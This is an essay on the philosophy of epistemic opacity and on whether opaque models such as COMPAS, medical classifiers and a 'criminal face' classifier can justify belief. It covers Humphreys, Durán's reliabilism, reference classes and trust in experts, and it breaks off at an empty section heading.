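# Opacity, hallucination and illusory explanations: how far black-box algorithms can be trusted as sources of knowledge

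## What makes an algorithm opaque, and what is epistemic trust?

A computational process is opaque to a person who does not know all the steps or factors that bear on whether its result is right. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other, or its owner keeps that secret. Philosophers of science began studying opacity when scientists came to depend on large computer simulations. The subject now also includes machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such models to read scans, and physicists use them to sort particle collisions. Courts use risk scores in decisions on bail, parole and sentencing, though some of these scores are built by older, simpler methods.

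People usually judge a source of information by seeing how it reached its answer or by hearing it explain itself. When the process is opaque, they cannot see it, so they also have trouble telling a true explanation from an invented one. Even the people who built a model, with complete access to it, are often not much better placed to judge its answers than everyone else. It is disputed whether any good grounds for believing those answers remain.

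### What a trained model is

The simplest case is a linear regression. Suppose an analyst wants to predict the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area in square metres, its distance from the city centre in kilometres and its number of rooms. The model has this form:

rent = b + (w₁ × area) + (w₂ × distance) + (w₃ × rooms)

The letters b, w₁, w₂ and w₃ stand for the model's parameters (the three w's are also called weights), and a computer sets their values rather than a person. The analyst collects data on a few hundred flats with known rents, and the computer finds the values that bring the formula's results as close as possible to those rents, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors. This search is called training. Suppose it yields 200, 12, −30 and 50. The predicted rent for a flat of 60 square metres, four kilometres out, with two rooms, is then 200 + 720 − 120 + 100 =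 900. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can see why the answer is 900 and that each further kilometre takes 30 from the rent. A mistake would also be fairly easy to see. If the weight on distance had come out as +30, so that remote flats cost more, the analyst would go back and look at the data.

A neural network extends the same idea. Its basic unit also multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In the original version, the perceptron of 1958, the unit then outputs one if the total passes a threshold and zero otherwise. Modern networks contain enormous numbers of these units arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The philosopher Florian Boge describes these networks mathematically as nested linear and nonlinear functions with sometimes hundreds of billions of free parameters.

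Training starts from more or less random weights. The computer runs some examples through the network and measures how wrong the outputs are, which gives a single number, the loss L. It then works out, for every weight w, whether a slight increase in w would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the better direction:

new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over batch after batch of examples until the loss stops falling. Nobody writes a rule such as "a dark patch with a ragged edge is probably a tumour". If the finished network contains anything like that rule, it is spread across the weights.

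This is why designers can know the training procedure completely and still not know what the trained model does. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that the procedure is not mysterious, and that students in a first course often have to program it themselves. But the same few pages of code, run on chest scans or on movie reviews, would produce two networks with nothing obvious in common, so reading the code reveals very little about either.

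Reading the weights does not help much. Duede and Davey call the trained network transparent only in a "numerically trivial" sense, because anyone with access can inspect the weights but nobody can survey them all. Reading a hundred billion weights at one per second would take more than 3,000 years, and the numbers would still mean nothing on their own. In the rent formula, w₂ means money per kilometre, but a weight deep inside a network multiplies the output of another, unnamed unit, and its effect on the final answer depends on thousands of other weights.

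### Humphreys's definition

The philosopher Paul Humphreys brought the term "epistemic opacity" into the philosophy of science in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*. He called computer simulations opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of their steps. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gives the more general definition that most later writers quote. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know some epistemically relevant element of the process at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X could not know all those elements, given the kind of being X is.

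On this definition, an algorithm is opaque relative to a particular person. The rent formula is opaque to a tenant who has never seen the weights, and stops being so when the landlord shares them. Essential opacity is a stronger condition that disclosure cannot remove. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, because they involve too many steps, carried out too fast, for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

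The length of a computation makes it hard to follow, while its speed is probably irrelevant. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, observes that even a trivial calculation runs too fast for anyone to watch, but that one can always read the log afterwards. For a big enough program, checking the log would take more than a lifetime. Creel adds that a person who had traced one input to its output would still know only that path, and might have no idea how the program treats other inputs.

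*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) raises a more basic objection, that it is unclear what the "epistemically relevant elements" are. If they are large chunks of the computation, such as the state of a simulated climate at the end of each year, there are few enough for scientists to know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions and multiplications, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, Humphreys's conclusion is in doubt. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer a repair, calling a computation opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart himself proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

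Beisbart had simulations in mind, but his version of opacity seems the better fit for neural networks. Every step in a network is arithmetic that a computer can recheck, and people seldom doubt that the arithmetic is right. They want to know why those calculations should add up to a diagnosis, which rechecking them doesn't explain. His version also treats opacity as a matter of degree, so research can make a network less opaque without making it fully clear.

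### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

Opacity has several causes, which call for different remedies. Jenna Burrell published the best-known list of them in 2016. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises her list, on which a system may be opaque because a company or state keeps it secret, because people lack the technical training to read it, or because of its scale and complexity.

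The standard example of secrecy is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. American courts use this commercial tool to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It uses the answers to 137 questions. One of these, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, is how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The tool produces a score from 1 to 10, and 8 or above counts as high risk.

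Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, received a high score, and the judge took it into account when sentencing him. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a calculation he was not allowed to see. The state's supreme court ruled 7–0 against him in 2016, allowing judges to consider such scores if they observe certain limitations and cautions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The court reasoned in part that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. A separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* records that Northpointe, which owns the algorithm, treats it as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

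COMPAS does not seem too complicated to understand. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reprints the formula that Northpointe published for its violence score. The formula is a sum of five weighted terms: the defendant's age, the age at first arrest, and three subscales for history of violence, education and work, and failure to comply with earlier orders. Northpointe's document prints the letter w in place of each weight's value. If this documentation is right, COMPAS is much closer to the rent formula than to a neural network. Whatever complexity it has does not seem to improve its accuracy. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, COMPAS classified 65% of defendants correctly, while a simple statistical model built by the researchers classified 68% correctly.

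The secrecy did damage public debate, though. Rudin and her colleagues plotted COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, against age. If Northpointe's documentation were right, the lowest scores at each age should fall along a straight line, but the line they found bends. They estimated that the general score drops by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, by 0.032 from there to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The news organisation ProPublica had assumed a straight line in its analysis, which concluded that COMPAS gives higher scores to Black defendants even after allowing for age and criminal record. Because age and race are correlated in the data, an analysis that gets the effect of age wrong can easily attribute the remainder to race. Rudin and her colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter, since they had to guess at the form of the model and only Northpointe could confirm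 the guess. If the weights had been published, anyone could have quickly checked both Northpointe's description and ProPublica's accusation.

Disclosure removes secrecy, but it does not by itself solve illiteracy. A defendant who cannot read code will not understand the algorithm better after receiving its source code, though a lawyer can hire someone who can read it. Disclosure also does not reduce the opacity that comes from scale. If a company publishes every weight of a large network, outsiders are in the same position as the company's own engineers, who could not follow the network either. *Seeing without knowing* warns generally against treating the ability to see a system as the ability to know how it works.

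### Algorithm, code and run, and what a network has learned

Creel considers only the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access to a system, leaving out opacity caused by secrecy or technical illiteracy. She finds that these people might want to understand the system's algorithm, its code or a particular run.

Knowledge of the algorithm means knowing the general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack this transparency because programmers have patched them over the years with fixes that work for no principled reason. Knowledge of the code means understanding how the program carries out the rule. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. Knowledge of the run covers the actual machine and data. A cosmic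 ray can flip a bit in the computer of a balloon-borne telescope, and no study of the algorithm or the code would reveal it. Creel also places one problem with risk scores at this level. If police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct, a score that counts past arrests will reproduce that skew, but someone reading the formula would see only a harmless-looking term for arrests.

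A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Creel notes that a neural network involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. Engineers know the first but generally not the second. Duede and Davey conclude that a trained network is also opaque at the level of the code, since nobody can say how the code implements a rule that nobody can state. Disclosure helps most with the run, because records of the hardware and the training data let outsiders look for corrupted or skewed inputs. Given time, it also helps with the code of an ordinary program, but the learned algorithm stays opaque even when every file is public.

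Boge divided the problem differently in 2022. In Doboszewski and Elder's summary, one dimension of opacity concerns *how* a deep network learns and another concerns *what* it learns. Particle physics illustrates the second. Physicists trained several kinds of model on simulated collisions. Sometimes they gave the models only basic measurements, such as the momentum of each track, and sometimes they added quantities that experts compute from these, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. The older kinds of model did much better with the experts' quantities. The deep networks did well without them and improved only modestly with them, apparently because training had already produced something equivalent inside the network.

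In that test, the physicists knew which quantities to look for because they had written the simulation. In a search for unknown particles they would not know, and a network might separate signal from background using a feature that physics has no concept for yet. Networks differ in this way from the simulations that Humphreys discussed. A programmer who simulates the climate starts with equations about air and water, so they know what the simulation is supposed to represent even when the computation is too long to follow. With a network, someone has to work out afterwards what it represents, and this may not be possible.

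### Trust, reliance and justification

Epistemic trust means believing something on a source's word without checking it oneself. Most of what anybody knows about history or medicine rests on it. Reliance is a weaker attitude, in which one expects a thing to work and acts accordingly, without holding it responsible as one would a person. Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) is the usual starting point for the contrast. A man who oversleeps because his alarm clock failed has relied on it and is annoyed. If his sister had promised to wake him and did not bother, he has a complaint against her. Writers on AI often use "trust" for both attitudes, which causes much confusion, since it may be sensible to rely on a model that could not be a proper object of trust in the fuller sense.

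A belief is justified when it is properly held rather than a lucky guess. Two doctors might both correctly believe that a patient has a tumour, one after studying the scan and the other after tossing a coin. Only the first doctor's belief is justified. A third doctor believes it because of a neural network's output, but neither she nor the network's makers can say what in the scan led to that output. Is her belief closer to the first doctor's or the second's?

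Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires transparency. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that it does, and that people should place their trust in the wider system of institutions and people around the model. Doboszewski and Elder reply, in effect, that people have long trusted instruments such as microscopes without understanding them, and that trust should depend on whether the method can be shown to be reliable in its setting. Their view draws on reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields truths. On this view, the third doctor would want to know the network's record on patients like hers. That may be enough, but she would be relying on the record alone and could not tell from the network's workings if this patient were an exception.

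### Hallucinations and explanations that only look right

A hallucination is a plausible but false output that a model produces itself, rather than copying from its data or input. For example, a language model (a network trained to produce text) asked for a study on sleep and memory may give a correctly formatted author, title, journal and page range for an article that does not exist. Errors can also come from the input. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries in a form of more than 130 items, over half of the forms will contain an error. A score computed from such a form may well be wrong, but the error came from the input, so it is not a hallucination.

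Explanations of models can fail in a similar way. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output. An illusory explanation is plausible but not faithful. Rudin gives the example of a risk model that uses age and criminal record but not race. Because both correlate with race, an analyst could build a simpler model that predicts the first one's outputs fairly well from race, and then claim that a person got a high score because they are black. That explanation would match the outputs and might well convince a reader, but it would be false as an account of what the model computed. An explanation can also be faithful but not plausible, such as a printout of every multiplication in a network.

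Opacity connects the two problems because it hides both errors in the output and false explanations of it. If the rent formula put a one-room flat at 9,000 a month, a reader could check its four numbers and find the faulty one. If a letting agent said the rent was high because of the good school next door, the reader could reply that the formula has no term for schools. With a network that had learned to predict rents from photographs and descriptions, a wrong figure would look much like a right one, and the reader would have no list of terms to check the agent's explanation against. The reader would have to test the explanation from the outside, for instance by deleting the school from the description and seeing whether the predicted rent changed.

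## Can we be justified in believing the output of an opaque model?

Philosophers disagree about when a doctor is justified in believing a neural network's diagnosis. Some hold that she has to see how the network reached it, while others hold that the network only has to be reliable, even if nobody can follow its workings. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has defended the second view in several papers since 2018.

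### The transparency view and computational reliabilism

Durán (2025) defines two positions in *Beyond transparency*. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output only if someone has shown her, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and she has reasons to think the algorithm did reach it that way. On computational reliabilism, Durán's own view, she is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. She does not need to see inside the algorithm.

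Durán adapts the reliabilism that Alvin Goldman set out in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Good eyesight mostly yields true beliefs, while wishful thinking does not, and people formed justified beliefs by looking at things long before anyone knew how the retina works. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies the idea to computer simulations and illustrates it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine has made one good cup, the next will probably be good too, whereas an unreliable machine that made a good cup by luck could easily make a bad one next.

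A customer cannot tell from one cup of coffee whether her machine is reliable, and Durán does not think a longer record settles the question either. He defines reliability as an algorithm's propensity to give mostly true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. The evidence for this propensity comes from what he calls reliability indicators, which he compares to the grounds for trusting a microscope. Its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, its users know roughly what they should see through it, and other scientists can accept or reject what those users report.

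Durán sorts the indicators for algorithms into three types. The first is technical performance, which covers accuracy, error rates, and how the developers collected data, chose the design and tested it. The second is scientific practice, meaning how far the algorithm uses established concepts, theories and expert knowledge. The third is what he calls the social construction of reliability, in which other people debate the results, try to replicate them and decide whether to accept them.

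Durán's example of an algorithm that does well on all three indicators is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers for drugs. Researchers used it in 2020 to pick out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Its search method had a good track record, and it contained a good deal of biological knowledge in a graph linking diseases, genes and drugs. Other scientists objected that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against viruses, endangering patients with poor immunity. The team largely accepted this limit, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. Durán thinks that technical performance is necessary for justification but never sufficient, and that no single indicator guarantees reliability. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the grounds for justification as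 defeasible reasons, which later evidence can overturn.

Reliabilists also have an argument against transparency itself. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that the explanation of a black box usually comes from a second program, which might display a heatmap or a decision tree. A doctor then needs a reason to believe that this program describes the first one correctly, and if she cannot follow its workings either, she is no better off. This is a good argument against explanations added to a finished black box, but it is much weaker against a model that people can read directly, such as a short formula for rents, because the model is its own explanation. Durán and Jongsma still count transparency as one more indicator of reliability.

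### The classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán applies both views to a notorious example. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) describe a neural network that sorts photographs of faces into criminal and non-criminal. They collected 1,856 ID photos of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without beards or scars. The 1,126 photos of non-criminals came from the web, and the 730 of criminals came from the police, some from published wanted notices. Wu and Zhang cropped every photo to the face and converted it to greyscale.

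The network classified 89.5% of the photos correctly, compared with the 61% it would have scored by always answering "non-criminal". Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.954, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen criminal's photo a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal's. Durán mistakenly reads the AUC as meaning that about 95% of faces were classified correctly, but his argument works just as well with 89.5%.

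Wu and Zhang expected doubts about the result and ran several checks. When they retrained the network on randomly labelled photos, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had not simply memorised the pictures. They also added visual noise to mask any traces of particular cameras, and accuracy fell to about 77%, still well above chance. They concluded that the faces of law-abiding men resemble one another more than the faces of criminals do, and called this a law of normality.

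These checks could all miss the most likely fault. Every criminal's photo came from the police and every other photo from the web, so any difference between the two collections would also separate the labels. Random labelling cannot detect this problem because it spreads both collections evenly over both labels, so a network that had only learned to tell police photos from web photos would drop to chance as well. The noise test addresses differences between cameras but not between facial expressions, and a man has reasons to look pleasant in a photo for his law firm's website.

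Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how easily this can happen. They took 1,721 police mugshots, labelled criminal, and 1,721 photos from a standard collection of faces from the web, labelled non-criminal. A simple classifier trained on 60% of the pictures was right on 95.86% of the rest. When they ran it on 689 photos from another research collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, it labelled 63% of the people criminal. The experiment proves that a score above 90% on held-out photos is compatible with having learned nothing about crime. It does not prove what Wu and Zhang's network had learned, because it used a different classifier and different photos.

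The project might have failed even with better photos. Bowyer and colleagues imagine pictures of one man before he ever thinks of a crime, after he has planned it, after he has done it, in prison, and after his release. Applying the label "criminal" to only some of these pictures implies that planning a crime, or being convicted of it, alters a face. Durán similarly objects that whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and that the network had no connection to any research on these. In his terms, it had some indicators of technical performance but none of scientific practice.

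Durán thinks transparency would not have exposed the fault. Wu and Zhang could have traced which functions inside the network accounted for its high accuracy, but he considers it circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it. He even says that the transparency view would justify believing that a given suspect is a criminal. That does follow from his definition, which requires reasons to think that the algorithm took a certain path but does not require the path to be a good one. But this seems a weak version of the view. An analyst who finds that her formula assigns higher rents to remote flats goes back to the data instead of believing the rents.

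Something like this happened with the faces. Wu and Zhang used a separate method to find which parts of the face best divided the two groups. On average, the criminals had a more curved upper lip (by 23%), a smaller angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth (by 20%), and eyes slightly closer together. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course, points out that a smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth. The method may therefore have found only that men smile a little in photographs on company websites and not in police files. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling, though not for fainter expressions, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw the non-criminal faces as more relaxed rather than smiling. This does little to answer the objection, since a relaxed look also depends on the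 circumstances in which the photograph was taken.

The measurements were useful only to people who asked how the pictures had been produced. Wu and Zhang had the same numbers and interpreted them as a discovery about criminals. Calling Bullshit had already identified the main weakness from the description of the training photos, without examining the algorithm. Transparency about the data was probably more useful here than transparency about the network would have been.

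### Belief and action in medicine

Reliabilists find their best precedents in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted it. Some writers conclude that tested accuracy should matter more than explanation in medical AI, and that patients will suffer if hospitals reject the more accurate model because nobody can explain it. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them may be a "lethal prejudice".

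The comparison with drugs justifies trust in an opaque model only if the model has been tested as well as a drug. Trust in aspirin rests on what happened to patients who took it. Developers often test a diagnostic model only by comparing its outputs with labels on stored images, which is a weaker test. To get evidence as good as a drug's, a hospital would need to try the model on its own patients and compare the results with those of its doctors' usual practice.

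Durán and Jongsma argue that an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its output without justifying her in acting on it. They imagine an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and many of the babies would never have fallen ill. Both groups believe the output and want to put safety first, but they disagree about which risk is worse, and they can't settle that by measuring the algorithm's accuracy. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to stay involved and patients to hear about the alternatives as well as the top recommendation.

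A reliable output can also mislead someone who takes it to answer a different question. Durán discusses a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and that put patients with asthma at low risk. The prediction was statistically right because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor would have had good grounds for believing that an asthmatic patient would probably survive, given the usual care. But if she had then sent the patient home, she would have removed the care that made the prediction true.

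### Is a good record enough?

Most users of a model have only its test results as evidence. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that these are not sufficient grounds for believing a deep network reliable. He calls such grounds "brute inductive considerations", meaning that the model is expected to work because it has worked before. He says the record of deep learning as a whole doesn't help, because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have discarded without reporting them. The record of a particular model on fresh test data is better evidence, but he finds two gaps in it.

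The same training procedure can produce many networks that score equally well on the test but behave differently afterwards, which researchers call underspecification. The test cannot show which of these networks the hospital has bought. Testing also misses rare cases. In some kinds of data, extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, and there are so many possible ones that even a large test set will miss most of them. If people could read the network's rule, they might work out where it would fail, but because they can't, they learn of these failures only after they happen.

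Duede also rejects the comparison with instruments, which challenges Durán's microscope example. Galileo did not understand how his lenses magnified, but he was right to rely on his telescope after testing it, because a stable physical process connected what he saw to the sky. Similarly, mercury expands when it gets warmer whether or not anyone has a theory of heat. A trained network runs on physical hardware, but it connects a scan to a diagnosis through a learned mathematical function, and no law of nature keeps that function accurate about tumours. No law of nature keeps a simulation accurate either, but scientists at least know its equations and the methods for solving them.

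A reliabilist can reply that this objection applies only to a crude form of the view. Durán requires more than a record of correct outputs, and he would say that the other indicators supply it. Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, on grounds that philosophers have yet to describe properly, so his position is closer to Durán's than it looks. The appeal to other indicators works well for BenevolentAI, whose designers built a good deal of biology into it. It works less well for a network trained on raw images with little medical theory in it, where most of the available evidence is the test score. A reliabilist can also insist that a belief can be justified because its source is in fact reliable, even if nobody can prove that it is. This may be right about justification, but a hospital choosing between two products still needs some way to find out whether they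 are reliable.

Distribution shift makes the trouble practical. It is a difference between the cases a model was tested on and those it now meets. IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, to hospitals in several countries. In South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another, though he notes that reports had also called many of IBM's claims exaggerated. (Disagreeing with local doctors is not quite the same as being wrong, either.)

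On this view, distribution shift shows that people overestimated the range of conditions in which the algorithm was reliable, so it is not a counterexample to reliabilism. The remedy is to test the algorithm again wherever conditions change. But people have to notice that conditions have changed and know which changes matter. A new scanner may make no difference or may make the output useless, and the users of an opaque network have little way of telling which until errors appear. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues for this reason that knowledge requires the model to be robust as well as accurate, so that its output would not easily have been wrong had things been slightly different. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, accept that extensive testing may partly make up for a lack of understanding, but they find it unclear how anyone should judge when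 the evidence is sufficient and varied enough.

Paul Humphreys also objected in 2020 that some errors are so bad that a single one should end our confidence in an algorithm, even though it hardly changes the overall success rate. For example, a face-matching system with an excellent record might place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. He describes the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software converted a number for horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4 without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path. Formal verification would have caught the mistake, so the users could have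 discovered before launch that the software was not reliable for that job. The reply is less convincing where no such check exists. After a disaster, one can always say that some indicator must have been missing, but this does not help someone who had to decide beforehand whether to trust the algorithm.

### Which figure applies to this patient?

Suppose that a network for reading scans is 95% accurate overall. Somebody then divides the test cases and finds that it is 98% accurate on nine tenths of them. Its accuracy on the remaining tenth, x, follows from the average:

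(0.9 × 98%) + (0.1 × x) = 95%, so x = 68%

The network is right about 882 of 900 patients in one group and only 68 of 100 in another, which makes it 95% accurate overall. When the question is whether there is a tumour, 68% is not far above a coin toss. If a doctor is seeing a patient from the smaller group, is she justified in being 95% confident in the output, or only 68%?

If the doctor knows which group the patient belongs to, she should surely use 68%, because the higher figure mostly describes other people. But the same reasoning applies to narrower groups. The patient is also over seventy, had her scan on an older machine and has had surgery before, and the network may do better or worse on patients like that. Each added detail makes the group more like the patient but leaves fewer cases to count. Eventually the group contains only this patient and this scan, and the network's accuracy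 is either 100% or 0%. The doctor wanted to know which. This is the reference class problem, and it is awkward for reliabilism because "the process that produced this belief" has no single success rate until someone decides which cases to count. Durán quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who argued in 2024 that any claim of reliability needs a method for fixing the range of cases. Durán treats this as a matter of how people design and test algorithms, and does not try to solve it there.

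A reasonable rule is to use the narrowest group that is defined by factors known to affect accuracy and still has enough cases to measure it. With 100 patients, an observed accuracy of 68% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. With ten patients, the margin would be nearly thirty, and the figure would be almost useless. The rule doesn't set a minimum accuracy. An algorithm that is right 68% of the time meets Durán's definition of reliable, which is being right "most of the time", but few doctors would start chemotherapy on its output alone.

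The right group also depends on what the output was. Wu and Zhang made this point themselves when answering alarmed journalists. They assumed that their classifier flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and put China's crime rate at 0.36%. On those figures, 100,000 men would include 360 criminals, and the classifier would flag about 320 of them, along with about 6,975 of the other 99,640 men. Only about 4.4% of the flagged men would be criminals, even if the classifier worked as well as they believed. Their sample did not show this because two in five of the men in it were criminals. A doctor who gets a positive result for a rare disease likewise needs to know how often positive results are right among patients like hers, and that rate can be far lower than the model's accuracy.

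All of this assumes that someone has identified the tenth of cases on which the network does badly. The developers will find it if they divide the test cases by age or by scanner and the errors happen to be concentrated in one of those groups. But a network may do badly on a group that nobody has a name for, such as scans with a certain faint texture, and then the only accuracy figure available is the overall 95%. A doctor who relies on that figure has done nothing wrong. On a strict reliabilist view, her belief about a patient in that group may still be poorly justified, because the process behind it is right only 68% of the time on such scans, and she has no way to tell that this scan is one of them.

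## Can a model be trusted as a human expert is trusted?

A patient relies on her doctor much as the doctor relies on the network. She can't check the diagnosis, and if hers were one of the unusual cases the doctor gets wrong, she probably wouldn't find out in time. Most people still think she is right to believe her doctor. The doctor's mind is opaque too, so anyone who thinks a model's opacity matters more needs to argue for it.

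### Hardwig on believing experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts from things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of them, but not all of them in one lifetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Plato and Locke thought poorly of beliefs like these because the hearer depends on other people's reliability and sincerity. Hardwig thinks such beliefs can be perfectly rational, because a layman is justified in believing a claim if he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it.

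The layman's reasons for believing a claim are about the expert, for instance that she has done the necessary research. They do not strengthen the case for the claim itself. Hardwig infers that a chain of people citing one another must end with somebody who has the evidence.

Scientists also rely on one another's work. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind it wanted. Many authors would not have known how a given number in the article was calculated. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. In a 1991 paper, he called the trustworthiness of a research community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

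He accepts that a layman may reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for a colleague. These suspicions matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments directly. But they are suspicions about a person, and it's not obvious what a patient should be suspicious of in a network.

### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, accepts this picture of science and argues that AI does not fit into it. Scientists use work they lack the skill to check. The colleague who did it could have invented data or stolen an idea. She has also made choices that involve values, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real cases. Koskinen argues that scientists have to trust her in the moral sense, as someone who could betray them and would be to blame if she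 did, rather than merely rely on her. Peer review and record-keeping limit the risk, but they work only if the reviewers and record-keepers are honest too.

This kind of trust is appropriate only toward an agent that can take responsibility, so it doesn't extend to instruments. Until recently this was not a problem, because every instrument had people behind it who understood it. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers, and a biologist who can't explain her microscope trusts its makers. But even the makers of a neural network don't fully understand it. Koskinen accepts Humphreys's view that such systems are essentially opaque, and she infers that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how they work, so scientists can rely on them blindly but cannot trust them.

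One of Koskinen's examples is a small, round, brightly coloured patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When they placed it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster. Koskinen says a scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster but might well miss an equally serious error that looked less silly.

Koskinen argues that philosophers have two well-supported views, one about how science depends on trust and one about how scientists now work, and that nobody has shown how to hold both. She doesn't tell scientists to stop using these models, and she has no objection when a network only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then justify by other means.

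### Is there really nobody to trust?

Relying on a classifier requires less moral trust than relying on a scientist, because a classifier has no motive to fake results for a promotion. Its use still involves value choices, but identifiable people make many of them and can answer for them. Developers decide how heavily to penalise a missed tumour in training, and a hospital decides what score is high enough to call a patient back. But nobody decided which patients the classifier would get wrong, and Koskinen seems to be right about those errors.

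Von Eschenbach's *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* proposes that trust should go to the people and institutions around a model. Many of them can be held responsible for its errors. A patient can sue a hospital, and a regulator can withdraw a product. But accepting blame for a result is different from being able to vouch for it. An insurer can pay for a wrong diagnosis without knowing any medicine. A manufacturer can vouch that it tested the network on 5,000 patients and reported the failures honestly, but it can't vouch for the output on today's scan. Reliance on a well-tested model is therefore not entirely blind, because responsible people vouch for the accuracy figure, but there may be nobody who can vouch for the individual diagnosis.

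Another way to find a responsible party is to treat the scientist and her model as a single agent. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that a tool can become part of a person's thinking even if she never monitors it, since she doesn't monitor her own memory either. Koskinen replies that a scientist who uses an ordinary instrument without thinking about it can still explain it when a colleague asks, or send the colleague to its makers. If the model is opaque, neither she nor its makers can explain it.

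Duede's objection to comparing networks with instruments still holds against the suggestion that a network needs no more trust than a thermometer does. No law of nature keeps a network accurate, and nobody knows what principles its calculations follow.

Duede finds that networks do not fit the category of expert either. A physicist who can't follow a proof may still believe the theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and referees have approved her work. This is acceptable only because there is a proof that other mathematicians can evaluate. Even if a network has something like reasons, its opacity prevents anyone from evaluating them. Duede argues that methods for estimating how the output would change if the input were different don't fill this gap, because scientists do not normally have to infer an expert's reasons from what she would have said about another case.

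Hardwig's chain of trust ends with someone who has weighed the evidence. When a patient believes a doctor who believes a network's output, no one in the chain has weighed the evidence about that patient. The doctors who labelled the training scans weighed evidence about other people. If scientists are justified in relying on networks, as Duede believes, the justification must be of a new kind.

### The charge of a double standard

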